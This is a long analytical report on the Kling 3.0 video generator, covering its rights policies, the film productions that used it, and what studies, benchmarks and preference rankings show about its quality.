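Kling AI relies mainly on users to guarantee that they hold the rights to everything they upload, including any rights in a person's likeness. Users also agree to cover the company's costs if their content breaks the law. Kling AI does not guarantee that its output is free of infringement. Like ByteDance in February, it makes the user responsible. A rights holder can send a complaint, and the company may then remove the material.

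Kling AI's *Community Guidelines* (2026), dated 8 September, ban unauthorised copying and adaptation of other people's work. The company says it checks content with software and human moderators and may refuse to generate a clip. It tells users to respect other people's likeness rights, but for adults the list of banned conduct mentions likeness only alongside insults, defamation and threats. A flattering scene with a film star might not obviously break that rule, though it could still break the terms of service. Both documents are more recent than the February launch, when the rules may have been different.

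There appears to be no published test of how often Kling 3.0 refuses to generate film characters or real actors. *T2VSafetyBench* (2024) tested an early version of Kling and found that it produced almost no unsafe content about public figures. That is a point in Kuaishou's favour, but the test used a much older version and did not cover the use of people's likenesses without consent.

Copyrighted characters are hard to filter out even when a company tries. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that image and video models can produce protected characters that the user never named. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. Kling 3.0 may rewrite short prompts before generating anything, as O1 does. If so, a filter that checks only the user's own words would miss whatever the rewriting added.

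The fear that AI video will replace film workers depends least on these issues. If a short generated scene can stand in for a day's filming, it can do so whether it came from Kling or Seedance, and whether or not anyone consented to the training.

### Why nobody named Kuaishou

None of the letters, lawsuits and union statements in the table is directed at Kuaishou or Kling.

| Date | Who acted | Against | Form | Complaint |
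|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Disney, Universal | Midjourney | Lawsuit | Copies of film characters |
| September 2025 | Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery | MiniMax, a Chinese company | Lawsuit | Copies of film characters |
| January 2026 | YouTube creators | Snap | Lawsuit | Training on scraped videos |
| February 2026 | SAG-AFTRA | ByteDance | Public statement | Use of voices and likenesses |
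| February 2026 | Five studios, then the MPA | ByteDance | Cease-and-desist letters | Training and copies of characters |
| November 2026 (hearing) | Zhao Liying | Douyin and its short-drama operator | Lawsuit | Use of likeness |

The most likely reason is that Kling 3.0 had no clip like Robinson's. The MPA said in its letter that it had been reviewing social media and finding infringing videos attributed to Seedance. Such a review only finds models whose clips people are sharing, and few people had access to Kling 3.0 at first.

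Better filters could also be part of the explanation, but the evidence for this is a single test from 2024. Size and nationality explain less. The studios also sued MiniMax, a much smaller company than ByteDance, over what they called "wilful and brazen" infringement by its video generator, Hailuo AI, according to PetaPixel's *Disney and Universal Launch Copyright Lawsuit Against Popular Chinese AI Video Generator* (2025).

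Kuaishou also has business reasons to deal with complaints quietly. Adobe, whose editing software is common in film and television, offers Kling 4.0 in its Firefly service. In June 2026 Kuaishou was in talks with the American investor General Atlantic about funding Kling before a stock market listing, according to Bloomberg's *General Atlantic in Talks to Lead Round for China’s Kling AI* (2026). A lawsuit from Disney would have been unwelcome to both companies, though neither connection shows that Hollywood chose not to act against Kling.

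Some complaints may also have stayed private. Axios was able to report the details of the MPA's letter to ByteDance because it had obtained a copy, but a studio could have written to Kuaishou without the press finding out.

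## The case for Kling as a production tool

Directors who use Kling mostly say it lets them make films they could not otherwise afford, and several have completed projects with it. But many of their public statements come from Kling AI's own events and press releases, and none of their productions appears to have published accounts that would let an outsider check the savings.

### What the directors say they gain

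Jon Erwin makes biblical dramas for Amazon's Prime Video. In the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*, he recalls that studio executives were sceptical when he pitched *House of David*, about the Old Testament king, and that he was told to "come up with a smaller idea". He says AI gave him the battles and crowds that his budget would not have covered. Yang Ik-june, one of three directors of the Korean science-fiction film *Raphael*, had far less money. Screen Daily reported that he said at Kling AI's Cannes panel in May 2026 that an unknown director could hardly find investors for a first feature, so AI was "not a choice but a necessity".

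Wei Li's argument for Kling is about working conditions. His earlier animated film *Jiang Ziya* took thousands of people four to five years, and he told the same panel that he was depressed for years afterwards. He said that whenever the director hadn't thought something through, other people spent part of their lives on the trial and error. A director who can test an idea in software wastes less of the crew's time.

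They all say that people still make the creative decisions. Diane Shorthouse, a producer of the animated film *Minibots*, said in Toronto in September that her team still decides on camera positions, lighting, performances and editing. That is believable for these productions, whose teams reject many of the clips they generate. It would be less true of someone who typed one sentence into Kling's Multi-Shot setting and let the software choose the cuts.

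Erwin also says that using generated crowds in his series *The Old Stories: Moses* did not cost extras any jobs, because the series "would have never been made otherwise". This is the adopters' best argument, but also the hardest to check. Without AI, Amazon might have spent the money on a different drama with real crowds, or not spent it at all. The argument is also hard to reconcile with claims about savings, since a studio saves no money on a series that it would not have made without AI.

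### *House of David* and *Moses*

*House of David* is the best-known production to have used Kling, and its first season drew 44 million viewers. AI was involved in 72 of that season's 850 effects shots, or about 8%, according to 中金在线's *可灵AI亮相TIFF首届官方内容市场 AI开始进入影视开发与制作决策流程* (2026), a text on a Chinese finance site that reads like a company release. UBC Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life* gives the number as 73, citing Erwin.

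Most of the AI shots people discuss come from the story of Goliath's origins. The team filmed actors against green screens and used AI to generate a dark sky, rain, mountains and winged angels. The entertainment site mxdwn lists Kling as one of five AI tools used that season, along with Midjourney, Magnific, Topaz and Runway. The team combined them with ordinary effects and editing software such as Nuke and Photoshop.

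The second season had 350 to 400 AI images, according to TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*. Erwin's production company, Wonder Project, said this was about five times as many as in the first season. This time AI generated battle scenes and enlarged crowds to thousands of people. The team used about 30 tools, not all of them AI.

It is unclear how much of this was Kling's work. Kling AI calls its software the show's "core foundation model" and says it generated "the vast majority of its production shots". More than 90% of the first season's effects shots involved no AI, so the company presumably means most of the AI shots. The company has also posted a quotation, apparently from Erwin, that calls Kling "the dominant force" behind both seasons. A copy survives in traeai's *Kling AI 在 House of David 中的作用*.

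Runway, an American competitor, claims credit for the Goliath sequence. *House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes with Runway* says its tools helped finish the sequence in a couple of weeks instead of four to five months. Vu Technologies' *House of David* (2025), from a supplier on the second season, also names a Runway model as the one that turned images into video. Kuaishou and Runway could both be partly right, because the team passed shots from one tool to another, but no independent source divides the credit between them.

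Neither season says much about Kling 3.0. The second came out on 5 October 2025, four months before the new version.

The best-known cost claim comes from Erwin, who says in Kling AI's release about the Cannes panel that the series cost "a third of what the studios told us we needed". Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, roughly agrees. He told the Miami Herald that each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios thought the show needed $12 million to $15 million. Erwin declined to tell the newspaper the budget. The claim therefore rests on two people who worked on the show, who compare its cost with an estimate for a version that nobody made.

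Even if the series cost a third of the estimate, AI may not explain all of the difference. For the second season, the production also moved some filming from Greece to Los Angeles, where actors performed in front of a large LED screen showing the background, a technique that predates AI video by years. Erwin also has a financial interest in the method, because in April 2026 he launched a production services company, backed by Amazon, that will rent its facilities to other studios.

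*Moses*, a three-part prequel with Ben Kingsley, is more relevant to the current software. Erwin filmed it in a week on a Los Angeles soundstage with a crew of about 100. The newspaper reports that such a project would previously have taken six months to prepare. For the parting of the Red Sea, the team tried 18 variations using Kling and a model from Luma. The water took less than an hour to generate. The crew then displayed a tidal wave on a 360-degree LED wall so that Kingsley could react to it.

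In another scene, the team used AI to turn cardboard boxes into the carved columns of the pharaoh's palace. Only 20 extras fitted on the set, so the team used it to add hundreds more. Erwin also used AI to make Kingsley look younger, but not to generate his performance.

Kling AI says *Moses* used the 3.0 series' 4K mode. That mode came out about three weeks before *Moses* did in mid-May, so the team either had early access or used 4K only for late work.

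### *Swords Into Plowshares*, and one shot from start to finish

The effects companies on the Chinese historical drama *Swords Into Plowshares* used Kling from early planning to final images. They found the AI-assisted work "three to four times more efficient than traditional CG", according to Briefly's summary of Variety's FilMart report. The summary does not name the companies, give the Kling version or specify whether they measured hours, money or finished shots. The series had final effects by March 2026, only weeks after 3.0 came out, so most of the work was probably done with an older version.

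A gain of this size in effects would reduce the whole budget by a smaller proportion. If effects make up a fifth of a series' costs, cutting their cost to a quarter would lower the total by 15%, because actors, sets and everything else would cost the same.

One shot in the series, of a scavenging raven, shows how the work is done. The team first generated a still picture of the bird and then animated it entirely in Kling. Variety's account leaves out the individual steps, but Adobe's *Generate videos using Kling* (2026), a guide to using the model in Adobe's Firefly service, describes the usual procedure for a shot of this kind:

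1. The artist settles on a still image. For the raven, this is where the team would fix its plumage, its pose and the light.
2. The artist uploads the still as the first frame and describes the movement in words. With Kling 3.0 a second picture can also set the last frame, so that the bird ends up in the right place.
3. Kling generates the frames in between, 24 for each second of video. A five-second shot has 120.
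4. The artist compares several attempts and keeps one. Reusing the same seed, a number that controls the randomness, produces a similar clip, which helps when only a small change is needed.
5. An editor trims the chosen clip and places it among the other shots.

Putting a raven in the same frame as filmed actors takes another stage, called compositing. An effects artist separates the bird from its background, places it in the filmed shot and matches its colour, focus and grain to the camera's. The companies on *Swords Into Plowshares* said that resolution and the way Kling stores colour were still limitations at this stage, and that efficiency "could skyrocket" once these were fixed. If a clip has a narrower range of colours than the camera footage, the artist can adjust it less before the join becomes visible.

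More complicated movement needs more preparation. Park Sin-woo could not get reliable choreography from written prompts for a rooftop fight in the Korean short *Girl with a Blade: Happy Day*. Chen (2026) reports in *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers* that Park's team built a digital model of Seoul's Yeouido district in the 3D program Blender and used it to guide Kling's shots. Real actors supplied the faces, expressions and movements. The short took about four months, and Park estimates that filming it with conventional effects could have cost 5 billion to 10 billion won (roughly $3.8 million to $7.5 million).

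Chen works for newspapers, not for Kling, and this is one of the few independent accounts of how a film was made with the software, though the estimate is Park's own. The claim that the film used Kling 4.0 comes from *AI 영상의 완성도를 높이는 방법* (이, 2026), an advertorial that Kling AI supported.

### *Raphael*

*Raphael* is the strongest evidence that a tiny team can finish a feature film with generative AI tools. Its makers filmed no actors and generated the characters, settings, voices and music. The 138-minute film opened in Korean cinemas on 25 November 2026. The Korean Film Council's *Korea's First Full AI Feature Film Raphael Makes International Debut at Cannes* (2026) reports that the team had seven people and used about a dozen of Kling's features.

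How much they saved is much less certain. In June, Yang told the Korean film magazine Cine21 that a live-action version would have needed about 300 staff and well over $7 million. The Korean Film Council lists that interview among its sources but gives a budget of "up to $2 million". 中金在线 puts the crew at 150 to 300. None of these sources gives the film's actual cost, so the saving can't be calculated from either budget.

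Comparing headcounts also exaggerates the difference in labour. Seven people working full-time for the 14 months of production would put in 98 months of work. A crew of 300 on a ten-week shoot would put in about 700, not counting editing or effects. By that rough measure, *Raphael* needed about a seventh of the labour, with about a fortieth of the people.

Production was also slow. *Raphael*, a company profile published by Korea's content agency, KOCCA, describes an 80-minute film due in the first half of 2026. The finished film is almost an hour longer and came out in November. Yang said the team corrected Kling's output in Photoshop to keep the characters consistent, and so completed fewer scenes a day than people might expect.

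Some of the extra work came from improvements in the tools. At first the team generated silent video and matched the actors' lips to separate sound. Yang told Cine21 in December that a tool that generated both together appeared partway through production, but that its clips did not match the tone of the earlier ones. He did not name the tool, though Kling 2.6 could do this. His co-director Moon Shin-woo said they replaced whole shots they disliked and had to give up a good deal of the planned direction and story. Baek (2026), in *AI movie 'Raphael' impresses visually, lacks fresh plot*, found the story weaker than the images.

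*Raphael* is therefore not a test of Kling 3.0 alone. Yang says in Kling AI's publicity that work began with version 1.0 in 2024. This probably refers to early trials, since full production started in August 2025, about six months before version 3.0 arrived. Its makers may also have used other companies' tools. A headline in the same issue of Cine21 recommends Seedance 2.5 for characters, Kling for dialogue and ElevenLabs for sound effects, although it does not mention *Raphael*.

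Kling AI and the Korean Film Council both call it South Korea's first full-length film made entirely with AI, but it was not the first to reach cinemas. Daum's *South Korea's first AI film hits theaters. But is it watchable?* covered the earlier release of *I'm Popo*, which opened on the same day as another AI film, *Man in Hanbok*.

### *Born of the Tide* and *Minibots*

Wei Li's *Born of the Tide*, which combines AI with conventional animation, is about the Tanka, a Chinese community that traditionally lived on boats. Kling AI says the production uses the 4K mode for dragon boat races, explosions and battles, so at least part of it must have been made with the 3.0 series or later. In a statement that Kling AI published, Wei praises the realism of the waves and of firelight on wet planks.

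中金在线 says that AI has shortened production by about a third, but doesn't attribute the figure to anyone or give a baseline. If Wei's comparison is *Jiang Ziya*, cutting four to five years by a third would still leave around three. Finishing in two thirds of the time means working one and a half times as fast, which is a much smaller gain than the one claimed for *Swords Into Plowshares*. It may also be more realistic for a whole film, since making images faster doesn't speed up writing and directing.

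*Minibots* is a family animation about tiny robots, directed by Tony Bancroft, the co-director of Disney's *Mulan*. Kling AI is its exclusive technology brand partner, so the company has a stake in how the film turns out. Human actors create all the performances and own them. In September, Shorthouse said the film was about half finished and due for delivery in 2027. She said a conventional film of this scale would take three to five years, but the published account does not include a start date for *Minibots*.

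Her team has 80 to 100 people, including writers, artists and voice actors, compared with the seven who made *Raphael*. Its size suggests that a producer with a larger budget may use AI to save time while keeping many of the usual jobs.

Shorthouse also gave a rare figure for the share of generated clips that are good enough to keep. She said the team often makes about 20 versions of a shot and 19 of them are unusable, for example because a character's hands or build may change between shots. At Kling's February prices for 1080p video with sound, 20 versions of a five-second shot would use 1,200 credits, of which only 60 would go toward the one usable clip. Her figure is more convincing than the praise around it because she gave it at Kling AI's own event, where she had good reason to be positive.

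She and Issa Sissoko, an AI director on the same panel, wanted more control from future models. For instance, they would like to change where a character is looking without changing the rest of the picture.

In Chinese financial coverage, the headline of 新浪网's *快手Q3财报里的AI增量* (2026) says that Kling 4.0, the newest version, is being used on the film *Minibots*, but the article itself mentions only Kling AI. The film was half done before 4.0 came out, so earlier versions must have produced much of it.

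For *House of David*, *Moses* and *Raphael*, the comparison is with a production that never took place:

| Production | Kling version | Claimed gain | Who supplies the figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *House of David* | Before 3.0 | A third of the cost | Erwin, with similar figures from Thomas | Studios' estimates |
| *Moses* | Probably 3.0, at least in part | Prepared and filmed in a week | Miami Herald, from its report on Erwin | Six months of preparation |
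| *Swords Into Plowshares* | Not stated, probably before 3.0 | Three to four times the efficiency in effects | Unnamed effects companies | Conventional computer graphics |
| *Raphael* | Several | Seven people instead of 150 to 300 | Yang and company publicity | An imagined live-action shoot |
| *Born of the Tide* | 3.0 or later for 4K work | A third less time | Company publicity | Not stated |
| *Minibots* | Probably 3.0, then perhaps 4.0 | Less than the usual three to five years | Shorthouse | Her experience of animation |

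Better evidence would come from a company that made similar shots both ways and recorded the hours. The effects companies on *Swords Into Plowshares* do both kinds of work, so they may have such records. Such a comparison would also help test similar claims about savings by producers of China's low-cost short dramas.

### Festivals, markets and Adobe

Kling AI now appears regularly at film markets, the trade fairs where producers look for investors and buyers for their films. In October 2025, before version 3.0, it screened ten shorts from a contest with more than 4,600 entries at the MIPCOM television market in Cannes, according to company publicity in Malay Mail's *Kling AI Redefines Content Creation with AI-Powered Films at MIPCOM Cannes* (2025).

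Kling's new controls were discussed at FilMart in March 2026. In May, Kling held its panel at the Cannes film market, where it also announced the *Minibots* partnership. In September, it had a forum, a stand and a drinks reception at the Toronto festival's first official market.

The panels and reception show that Kling AI wanted film customers and that some experienced filmmakers were willing to appear with it. They are not evidence that most producers at the markets wanted to use Kling, or that festival programmers liked films made with it, since a stand at a market is separate from a festival's programme.

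The evidence of acceptance is stronger in South Korea, though less of it concerns Kling. The Seoul Independent Film Festival and a production studio organised the November event where Park showed his short, and more than 200 people attended. Cine21's *연속특집① AI와 영화 실험은 끝났나?* (2026) reports that the Korean Film Council set up a fund of 2.2 billion won, about $1.7 million, for AI-based films this year. A public body is therefore paying for AI films, whichever model the filmmakers choose. But Park told Chen that Korean filmmakers were still divided and that he mostly saw AI used to cut costs or replace some effects work.

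The Chinese director Jia Zhangke defended the technology at the Busan festival in October. He said that filmmakers would learn more by making one or two AI films than from "emotional debates" (Baek, 2026, *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen*). Although this was not a Kling event, Jia had taken part in a Kling AI project that released nine AI shorts in December 2024, according to an earlier promotional feature in Screen Daily.

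Hollywood was more hostile, at least in public. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) reported in August that the industry had drawn "clear battle lines" against generative AI. Kane Parsons, who directed the summer hit *Backrooms*, said he would probably make the technology disappear forever if he could. Erwin's enthusiasm is therefore a poor guide to what other American directors think.

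Adobe's decision to offer Kling in Firefly is a different kind of endorsement, because it puts the model in front of people who already pay for Adobe's editing software. They can generate a clip and add it to a timeline with their other footage. Adobe evidently expects customers to want this, but the uses it suggests are mostly advertising, social media, explainer videos and trailers. For cinema, it mentions short films and planning scenes before a shoot. On 10 November, Firefly's timeline was still in beta, and it offered Kling 3.0 at 1080p or less, without the 4K mode that Erwin had long asked for.

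## The case that the launch changed little, and how good the video is

Kling 3.0 was much better than Kling 2.6 at building a clip from several shots. Its individual shots did not look clearly better than those from other models, and within months viewers preferred several newer rivals. The sceptics therefore had a good case about picture quality, but a weaker one about what the model could do.

### What the sceptics said

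No Film School wrote that the competing video models are "all kind of starting to look the same", explaining that each company quickly fixes the visible errors in its last version. The writer was more positive about AI assistants that help with editing, calling them "actually helpful at times".

*MSVBench* (2026), a paper from the same month, gives this some support. It compared 20 ways of making multi-shot video and found that OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 led, but openly available models were catching up fast. One version of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 had already matched the two leaders on consistency.

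Activant Capital, an investment firm, takes the opposite view. It argues that chatbots converged because there is only one kind of fluent English, while there are many kinds of good video. It describes Sora as having a painterly look, Veo as aiming for photorealism and Kling as giving the user frame-by-frame control. These are the impressions of a firm that invests in such companies and so has an interest in their being hard to replace.

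No Film School also suspected that the market had more money than users, but this underestimated the number of users. Kling already had its 60 million users, and by January, according to Caixin Global (2026), its sales were running at over $300 million a year, or about $5 per user. By October, according to *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (杨, 2026), Kling AI claimed more than 100 million users and yearly revenue of around $500 million, which is again about $5 per user. Business customers presumably pay a good part of that, so the typical user must spend very little.

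Later events have supported the first half more than the second. In November, the technology writer 魏琳华 (2026) reported in *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* that a funding round had valued Kling at about $18 billion. That is 36 times the yearly revenue Kling claims, and more than Kuaishou's stock market value.

Alexander Gorokhov of the Russian effects studio CGF is sceptical for a different reason. In his November 2026 column, *Seedance 3.0 и новые нейросети меня не волнуют. И вот почему* ("Seedance 3.0 and the new neural networks don't worry me. Here's why"), he writes that audiences won't see a single fully generated frame in the studio's projects. He thinks the race between new generators, each said to "kill" the previous ones, has so far had little effect on VFX in big films. CGF has worked with machine learning since 2014 and trains its own tools on its own projects.

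One of these tools takes footage of actors in front of a green screen and fills in a rough version of the finished scene. Without it, everyone on the team imagines something different behind the actors. The rough version isn't good enough to show in a cinema, but an artist can send it to a colleague and point out the one spot that is right, or use it to show what to avoid. CGF also uses AI for monotonous work, which Gorokhov says it does several times faster than a person.

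Gorokhov doesn't explain what a fully generated frame lacks, and the word "fully" allows for partly generated ones. He even praises Kling 4.0's "clean-up", presumably the removal of unwanted objects from footage. His account is good evidence of how one studio works, but an effects company also has a commercial reason to tell clients that generators can't replace it. The team on *Swords Into Plowshares* has already gone further, animating its raven entirely in Kling.

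### How blind rankings work

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a blind preference ranking. A visitor sees two videos generated from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks one. The company turns many thousands of these votes into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. If model A has the score Ra and model B has Rb, the share of comparisons that A should win is

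E = 1/(1+10^((Rb−Ra)/400))

Suppose A has 1,100 points and B has 1,050. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10 to that power is about 0.75. E is then 1/1.75, so A should win about 57% of the time. A 100-point lead raises that to 64%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 1,100 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

Kling 3.0 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' rankings in the first half of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* gave the Omni version 1,234 points in April, and the version had 1,232 on the list for silent video in June. The table gives the best-placed version of Kling 3.0 on each of three lists. The June figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and the August figures are from its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.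 The last column applies the formula to the two scores.

| List | Month in 2026 | Kling 3.0's place | Kling 3.0's score | Leader's score | Votes Kling should win against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, silent | June | 3rd | 1,250 | 1,357 | 35% |
| Text to video, with sound | June | 3rd | 1,099 | 1,211 | 34% |
| Picture to video, with sound | August | 13th | 1,071 | 1,192 | 33% |

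Kling 3.0 should win about a third of its votes against the leader on all the lists, even though it dropped from third to 13th. The lists set different tasks, and the main difference is how many models rank between Kling and the leader. By the August list's dates, nine of the 12 models above Kling 3.0 were newer.

Rankings also exaggerate small differences. On the June list with sound, the 12 entries from third to 14th came from six companies and were within 33 points of one another. The Kling entry at the top of that group should beat the one at the bottom only 55% of the time, so most of these models were almost interchangeable to ordinary viewers.

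The same list shows that version 3.0 was an advance for Kling. The standard 1080p model scored 111 points higher than Kling 2.6, which means that viewers should prefer the newer model about two times in three.

Sound seems to have been a relative weakness. Kling 3.0 trailed Seedance 2.0 by only 23 points on the silent list, but by 118 when viewers could hear the clips. The comparison is rough, because the prompts may have differed. Resolution can't explain Seedance's lead, because its clips were 720p and Kling's were 1080p.

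The top of these rankings changes often, so another strong launch was not unusual. In October 2025 Kling AI (2025) announced that Kling 2.5 Turbo was first for both text and picture prompts, less than a week after its release. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* describes how Grok Imagine 1.0, from Elon Musk's company xAI, entered both lists in first place a few months later. By June, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 had taken the lead. Batuhan Taskaya, a founder of the AI company Fal, estimated that in mid-2025 half of the top five models lost their places within about 30 days.

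Kling 3.0 has probably slipped further since August, because several strong models came out in the autumn. On a separate blind ranking called Arena, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ranked first on both video lists on 5 November. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the following week's results, listing Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 sixth and seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth. It didn't mention Kling, but Arena ranks a new model only once it has enough votes, so Kling 4.0 may have been too recent to appear.

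### Why a good clip is not yet a good scene

Voters in these rankings compare one clip against another and never have to watch two clips from the same model in a row, so two clips could each win their vote and still not fit together in a film. In the terrace conversation from Kling's guide, for example, the woman's glass of juice should not fill up again after she drinks, and the man should look towards her when the camera is on him alone.

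The difficulty grows with the number of clips. If each of the eight clips in a two-minute scene had a 90% chance of getting the woman's face right, and the errors were independent, all eight would be right only 43% of the time. A user would regenerate the bad clips, but someone has to notice them first. Small errors can also build up. *GroundShot* (2026), a paper on keeping characters consistent, observes that viewers compare each later appearance with the first clear one. A face that changes slightly in every clip may therefore look consistent from one clip to the next but wrong by the eighth.

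### Kling 3.0 in a multi-shot test

The most useful test of Kling 3.0 is *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026). *MSBench* gave 14 video systems scripts that specified the length, content and camera position of every shot and how it should join the next. Each system received 250 scripts for videos of four or eight seconds, and nine of them, including Kling 3.0, also received 50 scripts for 15-second videos, for a total of 3,950 videos. Software found the cuts, compared faces and checked camera angles, and an AI model that can interpret video judged whether events and objects matched the script.

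Kling 3.0 came third on the shorter scripts, behind Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3. It was third again at 15 seconds, with 77.4 points out of 100 against 79.5 for MiniMax H3, the leader. These are some of the results for the shorter scripts:

| Measure, out of 100 | Kling 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 53.9 | 74.3 | 79.6 |
| Composition, light and colour | 95.7 | 89.3 | 93.5 |
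| Timing of cuts | 31.7 | 82.4 | 70.0 |
| Right type of transition | 35.0 | 39.7 | 80.2 |
| Camera instructions | 30.0 | 57.8 | 58.1 |
| Same face from shot to shot | 66.0 | 58.6 | 78.3 |

The February launch did make Kling better at following a requested shot count. Kling 3.0 produced the right number of shots in 95% of its videos, compared with roughly 28% for Kling 2.6. Only one system, a research model that receives the length of each shot as a separate input, timed its cuts better.

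However, the new model's pictures scored slightly lower than the old one's, and ranked 11th of the 14 systems for composition, light and colour. Across all the systems, these scores had almost no correlation with the overall ranking (0.08, where 1 would mean the same order). Someone who watched a few single shots in February could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

Kling 3.0 has a weakness in transitions that matters for film work. When a script called for a dissolve, fade or wipe, the model produced a hard cut more than 90% of the time. An editor can add the missing transition, but a dissolve uses up a few frames of each shot because it overlaps the end of one with the start of the next.

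A changed face is much harder to repair. Kling 3.0 scored 58.6 for keeping faces the same, about level with Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 but 20 points below Seedance 2.0. Kling 2.6 scored higher, but that is misleading because its score covers only the 17% of its eligible videos that had more than one shot. Kling 3.0's score does little to support Kling AI's promise of characters who are "always locked in". But Huang and colleagues described the characters only in words, and a director who supplied reference pictures, as Kling recommends, would probably get more consistent faces.

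*CaT-Movie* (2026) points out that many consistency scores measure how similar two shots look, so a model can raise its score by repeating the same framing and never moving the camera. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 followed camera instructions about equally well, so this is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between them.

Huang and colleagues also checked their results against human opinion. Three people compared 540 pairs of videos, and their ranking of the systems closely matched the automatic one, with a correlation of 0.87. All three were computer vision researchers, and film editors might have judged awkward cuts more harshly. The scripts were also short, averaging fewer than three shots, compared with 7.7 in *MSAVBench* (2026), a test of video with sound.

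### Two other studies

ByteDance's report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) rates the company's own model and Kling 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one comparison, Seedance comes first or equal first in 28 of 30 categories. The exceptions are more informative, since ByteDance has no reason to invent a rival's strengths. Kling 3.0 beat Seedance 2.0 on surreal motion, by 3.86 to 3.57, and the two tied at 3.57 on instructions that combined several shots. Kling did worse at matching the features of several people or objects at once, scoring 3.43 against 4.00 for Seedance and 3.71 for the older Kling 2.6.

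*PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured things that editors care about and most studies ignore, though it did not test Kling. It used about 1,000 sequences from existing footage, much of it professionally edited, averaging just over five shots each. Models generated their own versions from descriptions of these sequences. AI evaluators then checked, for example, whether a broken object stayed broken, whether a character's feelings developed sensibly, and whether people in separate shots seemed to look at each other. They also checked whether the videos followed the 180-degree rule, which keeps the camera on one side of two people talking so that they don't appear to swap places.

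A research model called ShotStream scored highest for visual fidelity, with 0.994 out of 1, but only 0.601 overall. Seedance, which scored highest overall, got 0.981 for fidelity but 0.617 for the development of emotions. Ten experts rated a sample of 25 sequences, and their scores agreed fairly well with the automatic ones. These results make it unlikely that the gap between looks and continuity is unique to Kling, though the study can't show how large the gap was for version 3.0.

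### Hands-on tests and reviews

No independent panel of directors, editors or effects artists appears to have evaluated Kling 3.0 in a published test. The closest study may be *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video* (2026), which is about advertisements. It concludes that cinematic ads need separate standards from films, including whether the message and the brand stay coherent. An editor's approval of an AI advert is therefore limited evidence of how well AI video works for drama.

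Most other hands-on tests come from technology writers and companies. Everypixel Journal's *New Wave In AI Video Generation* recommends Kling 3.0 where realism matters most, though it was the most expensive model in the comparison. The reviewer advises users to write camera directions into the prompt. The reviewer preferred Runway's Gen 4.5 for composition and mood.

Later tests of Kling 4.0 show which problems remained after another version. In November, 魏 compared it with three other current models and listed complaints from people who make AI video for a living, including that a lead character's face changes between shots, noodles twist unnaturally around chopsticks, and Chinese shop signs come out as gibberish. The same month, 李娜 tried to generate a convincing dance with Kling 4.0 for 雷峰网's *实测可灵4.0*. She found that AI had removed many of the steps of filming, but people still had to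 do all the choosing, correcting and redoing.

In October, gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026) summarised comparisons from The Decoder in which Kling 4.0 kept up with Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 but did not clearly beat them. The writer wondered whether quality was starting to level off, since for two years each new version had been visibly better than the last. A few side-by-side clips can't establish that, and they wouldn't show the kind of progress that Huang and colleagues measured.

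Critics have had few finished films to judge. Baek disliked the plot of *Raphael*, which better software would not necessarily have improved, and the film opened too recently to tell how audiences have received it. The popularity of *House of David* doesn't show how good the AI video is either, because its viewers were mostly responding to actors, sets and conventional effects.

Advertising juries have been more welcoming. According to 杨, two works made with Kling won gold at the Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's main festival, in the summer of 2026, though his article reads like company publicity and doesn't name the winners. An advert needs to keep a face consistent for a minute at most, which suits current models far better than a feature film does.

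### What Kling 4.0 set out to fix

Kling AI's aims for version 4.0 suggest what 3.0 may have done poorly, though companies also advertise improvements to things that already worked. The company promised steadier fast motion and smoother large camera moves, such as following or circling a character. It said that problems with both were common in AI video generally, and that Kling had always been strong in quiet, emotional scenes.

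The Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), an outside tester, agreed on both points in *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*. After spending tens of thousands of credits on version 4.0, the blogger found its movement clearly better than the previous generation's, especially in complicated fights. In a street chase, the hero fell onto a cardboard box, which bent under his weight. The blogger also credited earlier versions with good facial expressions and image quality.

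The South Korean director Kim Sung-soo had a shot of this kind in his AI short *Worm Train*, in which passengers and giant insects are packed into a railway carriage and keep bumping into one another. His team completed the scene after getting a test version of Kling 4.0 in September. This suggests the earlier software couldn't produce it, though the story comes from the launch publicity.

Huang and colleagues' results only partly support the inference. Kling 3.0 scored 88 out of 100 for physically believable movement, close to the best, but the scripts lasted only four or eight seconds, which left little time for errors to appear in a fight scene. The 14 systems were generally weak at camera moves. They followed a request for a tracking shot, in which the camera moves with its subject, only about 27% of the time, compared with 74% for a still camera.

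Other changes match complaints filmmakers had already made. Version 4.0 can store colour at 10 bits, which gives 1,024 levels each of red, green and blue, compared with 256 in ordinary 8-bit video. The effects companies on *Swords Into Plowshares* had named colour as one of their main limitations. Users can now specify up to ten frames in a clip instead of two, and combine up to 15 pictures, videos, characters and voices as references.

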